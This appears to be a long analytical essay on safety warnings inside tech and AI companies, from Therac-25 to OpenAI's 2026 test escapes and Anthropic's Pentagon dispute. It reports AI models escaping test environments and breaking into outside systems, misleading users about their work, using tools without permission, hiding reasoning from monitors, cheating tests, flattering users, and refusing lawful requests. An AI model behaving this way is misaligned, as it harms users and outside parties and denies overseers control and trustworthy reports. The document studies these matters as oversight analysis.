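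The Therac-25's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software for nearly all of the machine's protection against overdoses. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, AECL's first safety analysis did not cover the software, and when problems began, investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and examined only that. A fuller analysis included the software, but *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* notes that AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event, without asking how or why the software might fail.

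Ariane's developers and AECL both trusted software too readily, but they made different mistakes. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought to include, and that the Therac-25 was fairly unusual because its programmers had also made coding errors. Ariane 5 belongs to the more common type. Its software did what the specification asked, so better programming alone would not have prevented the failure.

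At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the machine gave two patients overdoses within a month in 1986. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault, which appeared when the operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. The users understood the danger before the designers did and had to convince them. Somebody inside AECL may have had doubts too. Leveson points out in her later account, *Medical Devices*, that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so outsiders have only partial information about how the company developed and managed the software.

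## Warnings inside AI companies before release

AI companies leave a fuller record of internal doubts than the Therac-25's maker did, because their employees argue by email and chat, and some later show the messages to reporters.

### Uber, Bard and the first GPT-4o

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that tested Uber's self-driving cars on public roads, warned executives and lawyers by email that the cars were routinely having accidents. He wrote that cars were damaged nearly every other day in February and that several drivers seemed badly vetted or trained. He wanted Uber to take most of the cars off the road and to put a second person back in each car, because the company had recently cut the crew to one. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December.

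Five days after Miller wrote, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, alone in the car, was looking at her phone. The board named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause, and also found that Uber had assessed its risks and supervised its operators poorly.

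Miller had not predicted the software fault, but he had complained about the operators, and a second person in the car might well have seen Herzberg in time. It isn't clear that anyone had overruled him before the crash, since five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme. But Uber could have parked the cars quickly, and it did park them after the crash. Some of Miller's alarm may have seemed overdone. The board counted 37 crashes involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. When his email came out, Uber said its team was focused on returning to the road safely.

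In March 2023, someone at Google overruled a warning about Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed the risks of Google's AI products had recommended against releasing Bard because it made false and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited experiment, with safeguards and disclaimers.

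Before Google released Bard on 21 March 2023, one employee told colleagues that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. Bard continued to make things up after its release, as its competitors did, but no public record links it to a disaster of that kind. The employees who reviewed Bard were right that it was unreliable. They may have overestimated the harm it would do, or its disclaimers may have prevented some of that harm.

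OpenAI staff complained about the testing of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, rather than about the model itself. Ayag, summarising a Washington Post report for the news site Rappler, writes that three unnamed employees accused OpenAI of rushing the safety tests to meet the launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the work had been stressful for staff.

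Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, left the company that same month. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's leaders say they'll 'keep elevating' safety*, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Neither Leike nor the three employees identified a fault in GPT-4o. Their warnings were about the limits of what had been tested and, like an engineer's objection to leaving a Patriot switched on for days, gave managers little idea of what might go wrong.

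### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company weighed its testers' unease and decided to release the update anyway.

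OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the ones that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

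Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. So did an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for a while. The company decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the favourable results.

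The A/B test was almost bound to mislead because people tend to like a model that flatters them, so the fault would have shown up as an improvement. The automated tests did not measure flattery. The testers' impressions were therefore the only evidence of the problem, and the testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who could not put a number on his worry about cold rubber.

Boisjoly said what he was afraid of, but none of OpenAI's testers explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their warning was too vague to act on, and the company also overruled it. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers find something slightly off in updates that turn out fine. If they do so with most updates, launching this one was a reasonable decision that went badly.

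OpenAI could reverse its decision much more easily than NASA or Boeing could have. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update was not working as intended, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The quick reversal limited the harm but didn't rule it out, because some people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to this use, which had been much less common a year earlier.

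Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the testers' comments and the lack of a sycophancy test as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. OpenAI largely agreed and promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to act on testers' judgment even when A/B results looked good.

### The tests of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got out of their testing environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had instructed them to do this. Because the harm happened before any release, a warning given just before the launch decision would have come too late to prevent it.

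Two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. The full report, as reprinted by DT Next, says that executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The reporters saw messages from the exchange. The employees, who remained anonymous, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

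OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The New York Times discloses in its report that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. The lawsuit is a reason to read the newspaper's wording carefully, but not a reason to think the messages are false.

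A month earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had noticed models breaking the rules of their tests. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June. Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the staff on call looked into the alert and decided not to stop the test.

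These warnings failed in different ways. If the newspaper's account is right, executives knew of the warnings emailed to them and overruled them to keep to a schedule. The team's observations in May did not reach the people who needed them, much as Dunn's memos stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox. The staff on call in June received an alert and misjudged it. It is unclear from either account whether the two employees who wrote to the executives were connected to the team that noticed the problem in May.

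The emails warned about poor monitoring, and nothing in the newspaper's description suggests that they predicted a break-in at another company. They look prophetic after July, but Fischhoff's experiments with students show how easily hindsight creates that impression. The emails did identify a weakness that OpenAI has since conceded. Its automated monitors had not covered the tests in question, and the company now requires them for all tests in which its stronger models use tools.

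OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to stop. Pausing for a false alarm usually does no harm beyond interrupting a test.

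People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting heard. When researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed in July that they could break into its systems, the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report sat in the official channel until one of the researchers directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded. An official channel evidently doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

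### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The July incident alarmed staff across the industry. That month, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment.

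The resignation surprised people less inside Anthropic. One employee told colleagues in a message, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. Some staff at several companies pressed their executives for a pause. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow down in making AI models more capable. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

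Coxon objected to the two companies' whole direction rather than to a particular model or test. Widder and colleagues found that this kind of concern is the hardest to resolve, yet here the chief executives said publicly that they shared it. Their reasons for continuing concerned other companies. Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. The companies feared that an agreement among themselves might break competition law, and Chinese firms were not far behind. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

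The executives largely agreed with the warning, but each company had reasons not to act alone. OpenAI did pause the training of its most advanced models later in September, after discovering that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. It is therefore hard to credit the pause to Coxon or to the letter.

### A model withheld

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. The company said that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarises what Saachi Jain, who is in charge of safety at OpenAI, told The Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at long tasks without human help, but it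 did worse in tests of whether it acted as the user intended. It was more likely to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without permission, using outside tools even where that could be dangerous.

This is the clearest public case of an AI company heeding its own testers. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, which was an awkward time to do it. The testers also had tests that measured the behaviour they were worried about, which their colleagues had lacked in April 2025. A manager could compare GPT-6.1's results with those of earlier models instead of having to trust someone's feeling that something was off.

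OpenAI also had stronger reasons to listen than it had a year earlier. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the July break-in, and another escape so soon afterwards could have been ruinous. Recent accidents probably made the company listen, as they had in Widder's crane case. As with Citicorp's repairs, no one can know what would have happened without the decision. The decision was also less final than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

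### Three dismissals

Three days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had worked on monitoring its models. Korbak had also been the company's main technical contact with METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the July incident.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager had cited how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to follow its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too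 much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify what the three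 had done.

Without those specifics, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone who warns colleagues about a danger can also mishandle a document. The two sides hardly disagree about the danger itself. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In its statement, the company endorsed the researchers' call to preserve monitoring and promised to go ahead with contracts for outside safety assessors.

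The effect on other OpenAI employees doesn't depend much on who is right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR Korbak lost his job over can only be sure of avoiding trouble by having fewer such conversations. OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining what the three did wrong, but it says it generally keeps employment matters private.

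Staff at OpenAI had been fairly outspoken until the dismissals. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the researchers' claim that nearly 400 employees signed a petition in July calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Another employee, David Robinson, resigned around the time of the dismissals and criticised the company's attitude to risk.

### The November report

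People inside the companies were still talking to reporters anonymously in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Their reasons were that rewarding a model for passing tests during training can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced models were increasingly hiding their reasoning or giving false explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some of the sources thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

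OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic as saying it might hold models back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

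Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the staff at two large companies and may not be typical. The July letter, with 1,300 signatures, is better evidence that such worries are widespread. According to the Axios report, the worries concern particular models and behaviour. Anthropic pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-in supports this, since a company that withholds a model from customers may still test it or use it for its own research.

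### What leaks and company accounts leave out

A warning leaks only if an employee is unhappy enough to talk and a reporter finds the story interesting. Both are far more likely once something has gone wrong. The two employees' emails became public about two months after the break-in. Leaked warnings, like those found by accident inquiries, are therefore more likely to be ones that somebody ignored and that turned out to be right.

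Companies are selective in a different way about what they disclose. OpenAI explained the flattering update after users had noticed it, and disclosed its part in the July break-in after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. Such accounts tend to describe what happened and the repairs well, but are weaker on who decided what. The AI commentator Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The company's August account described the team that noticed a problem in May, but the emails to executives became public only through the newspaper. By contrast, companies have good reason to announce a decision to withhold a model.

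Neither kind of source is likely to record a false alarm, or a small concern that led to a quick repair. These gaps also make it risky to compare companies. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also broke into outside systems during tests, but the newspaper describes no ignored emails at those companies. This may be because nobody there gave a warning or because nobody leaked one.

### Does Vaughan's theory fit AI companies?

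In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting towards disaster in the way Vaughan described at NASA, through the normalization of deviance. They name four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, which comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. The second is structural secrecy, which arises because safety teams, product teams and leaders work separately and see different information. The third is false assurance from past success, when a company treats each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, because AI companies largely write their own safety rules and judge whether they have kept them.

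The paper draws these mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which it says were chosen because they are exceptionally well documented. But those records exist because each case ended in disaster, so this criterion favours disasters. Nearly any large company with competitors, separate departments and a run of successful products would show at least three of the four mechanisms. As with Ding's waterfall projects, the comparison lacks organisations that had these mechanisms and came to no harm.

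Barkett and colleagues accept that the evidence on AI companies is consistent with either normalization of deviance or learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing the two by tracking how each company revises its safety policies. A company that is learning should revise them in response to new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them in response to competitors' moves. By that standard, OpenAI's new rules after the flattering update and after July look like learning. But two revisions are far too few to tell, and both followed embarrassing public failures, when almost any company would tighten its rules.

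The events of 2026 fit some parts of the theory better than others. Structural secrecy describes the May observations well, since the knowledge stayed with one team and OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone deliberately hiding it. The executives reportedly answered the two employees by appealing directly to the release date, which is a cruder form of production pressure than Vaughan found at NASA. Normalization fits less well, because it should make a danger seem ordinary to the people closest to it, and many staff at these companies were plainly frightened. The paper acknowledges that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but argues that awareness doesn't help while the organisation stays the same.

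The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the best candidate for normalized deviance, though OpenAI has published only the decision and not the reasoning behind it. The staff on call may have concluded that the new alert was nothing unusual because they had seen models misbehave before without harm. NASA's managers reasoned the same way about burnt O-rings. But if the staff misread the alert, Vaughan's theory does little to explain their decision.

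The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is evidence against a steady drift, at least in the months after a scare. But NASA's reforms after Challenger didn't last, so the policy revisions that Barkett and colleagues want to study would be most informative if made after a year or two without a break-in by an AI model.

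## AI developers who warned the organisations using their systems

Developers who warn an organisation about a system they supplied have to convince a customer that usually knows less about the technology and can often buy from somebody else. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that customers committed to a technology tend to be surer of it than the people who produce the knowledge behind it. He calls this the *certainty trough*.

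### The certainty trough

MacKenzie developed the idea while studying American nuclear missiles for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads should land. To estimate it, engineers fired test missiles, mostly from California towards the Marshall Islands. In a nuclear war the missiles would have flown north towards the Soviet Union on untested paths, so the engineers had to make assumptions about how well the test results would apply to those paths.

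The engineers who produced the estimates knew these assumptions and had some doubts about them. Officials who backed the missile programme but only used the estimates had fewer doubts. People outside the programme had the most, especially supporters of bomber aircraft, which competed with missiles for money. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the engineers' work, the line starts fairly high, falls into the trough for the committed users and climbs again for the outsiders.

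In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) draws a curve in which the people most confident in a technology are those at a middle distance from the work. He offers it as a rough sketch of what several pieces of research suggest, and calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. Because distance from the work has no units, someone applying the curve could find out who was overconfident and then place them in the middle.

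NASA's estimates of the shuttle's risk only partly fit MacKenzie's theory. Managers were far more confident than working engineers, as he would expect. But the company that made the main engines trusted those engines much more than the engineers at NASA, its customer, did.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a similar objection in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), based on interviews with climate modellers and time spent working among them. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' faults. They had put years into the work and could slip into talking about a simulation as if it were the real atmosphere. Lahsen also found it hard to separate producers from users. Many groups contribute parts to a climate model, so a scientist who wrote the code for clouds may have to trust the code others wrote for oceans.

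Lahsen's objection matters for any warning from a maker to a customer. The maker may overestimate or underestimate the risks of its own product, and a maker who gives no warning may just be overconfident, as the Therac-25's manufacturer was.

### Bing and the veterans' contracts

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing the then unreleased GPT-4 into the search engine Bing. OpenAI reportedly said that the model needed more training to reduce its inaccurate and bizarre answers. Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February anyway. Within days its chatbot was insulting some users, and a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

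Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for fun. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions. As with the Patriot's clock, the problem arose when people ran the system for longer than its makers had expected, and restarting the system fixed it.

If the newspaper's sources are right, Microsoft heard the warning and went ahead anyway. It may have shared OpenAI's doubts about how the model would behave and decided that getting ahead of Google was worth some embarrassment. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said around the launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". MacKenzie's theory is about what people believe, but a customer's actions also depend on what it stands to gain.

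In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool that used an AI model to pick out contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings that June. The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

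The tool's developer advised that staff review contracts before cancelling them, but he told reporters this after he had left the job, so it isn't evidence that he warned the department in time. The department said that its staff did review the contracts before cancelling any, which would mean they were already following his advice. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, but officials may have had other reasons for cancelling them. The theory requires both that the developer doubted the tool and that people at the department trusted it more than he did. He plainly doubted it, but it is much less clear that anyone there trusted it more.

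### The demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is far better documented because it led to two lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but the terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

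In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

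Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

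Amodei refused the Pentagon's request on 26 February. He explained the limit on weapons by saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media about an hour later and formalised it under two laws on 3 March.

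### Reliability and surveillance

Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly a designer's warning about what the product could do. A source close to the company told Shah that Anthropic was offering a product safety judgment and was not accusing the Pentagon of planning either use. The source said that AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could mean "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". Hawley had warned of much the same weakness in the Patriot's automatic mode.

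Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance was mainly about values. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its view that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic also argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Officials can often lawfully obtain scattered facts about a person, and an AI system could combine them into a profile of everybody in the country without breaking any explicit prohibition. Better technology would gradually remove the stated objection to autonomous weapons, but it would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance by making surveillance more effective.

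Anthropic's technical warnings and moral objections overlapped. The company told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which is a point about reliability, but it also said that giving up either of its limits on Claude's use would contradict its "deeply held values". In January Amodei had published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. A Pentagon official who had read it could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would ever call Claude reliable enough for a weapon. Cuellar's work on the deaf effect suggests that people dismiss a warning more easily when they suspect it is politically motivated, and Anthropic delivered its technical warning and its moral objection in the same emails.

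Amodei based the technical warning on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude. He wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic publicly gave no error rate and no test that a future model would have to pass. An error rate would have been hard to give because it depends on the weapon, its sensors and how crowded the sky or street is, and the public argument was about a contract clause rather than a particular weapon.

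Anthropic's warning was about the limits of what had been tested. Its usage policy describes the forbidden uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". This resembles telling the Army that nobody had run a Patriot's computer for four days. Both warnings can justify a precaution without identifying a fault. In summer 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic, broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents make the general point about unpredictability more believable, but they are little evidence of how often Claude would pick the wrong target.

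### The Pentagon's case

An AI model that refuses a lawful request during an operation has failed, just as it would have if it had crashed. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions created this danger, and it had some evidence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the record in the appeal also describes refusals over threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem once it knew.

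The Pentagon also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

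Michael's most worrying example was a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin's account includes only Michael's side. If he described it correctly, it was a poor arrangement for a war. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to act, too little time to get permission from a company in San Francisco.

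Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was only a contract. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it, could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A refusal that Anthropic has trained into a model could still stop an operation, because it remains in the model after delivery. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it and should catch many such refusals, but it can't test every situation. Anthropic has argued that models behave unpredictably in new situations, and that applies to unexpected refusals as much as to unexpected attacks.

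This was a good reason for the Pentagon to worry about how Anthropic trained Claude. It was a weaker reason to insist on the contract language, because deleting two clauses would not have changed what Claude was trained to refuse. The government more or less conceded this in court when it said that, whatever the contract allowed, it would still fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance.

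The Pentagon also argued that Amodei lacked democratic authority, because voters choose the president who appoints the Secretary, and nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Anthropic accepted part of this argument, writing in its February statement that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

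Elected authority can settle only some of the questions in this dispute. Suppose tests show that an AI-controlled air defence weapon stops 95 of every 100 incoming missiles and fires on one of every 10,000 friendly aircraft that fly past. Officials who answer to voters should decide whether that is acceptable, and in a desperate war they might accept much worse. But if the weapon actually fires on one in 500, their decision can't change that rate. The people who build and test the weapon have to find out what the rate is. Permitting "all lawful uses" allows the military to try uses that are lawful but far beyond what the system can do.

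### Two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on almost everything. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

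The judge drew much of her evidence from the government's own conduct. Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could use hidden access to disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this claim and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei about the contract and written, "I think we are very close here".

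On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function.

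Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense whenever it trains the model to refuse something. He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, it didn't matter that Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, because the Pentagon would need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

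Henderson thought this stretched the word "manipulate" too far. The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took Congress to mean deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Bot Mutiny quotes her calling this "honest and upfront enforcement", which she thought the law did not cover.

| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
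|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Designation | Set aside | Upheld |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings don't conflict on that point. They are much harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rest on the same facts and record. Lin stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years and punished Anthropic only once the argument became public, while the majority stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was excluded only when it refused the clause. Both sequences are accurate, but the public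 argument and the refusal came within weeks of each other, so the timing alone can't show which one led the Pentagon to act.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In the closing passage of the opinion, reprinted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and equally sobering that an unconstrained one might invent targets. He concluded that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The Cato Institute would rather have Congress write the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

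On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

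### Ignorance of limits or a dispute over authority

At least in what they said, the Pentagon and Claude's maker were fairly close on what Claude should do in February 2026, but they disagreed about who would decide when that changed. Hegseth called the maker's concerns understandable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The record doesn't show the disagreement that MacKenzie's theory would predict, between a Pentagon convinced that Claude could run a weapon and a maker that knew better.

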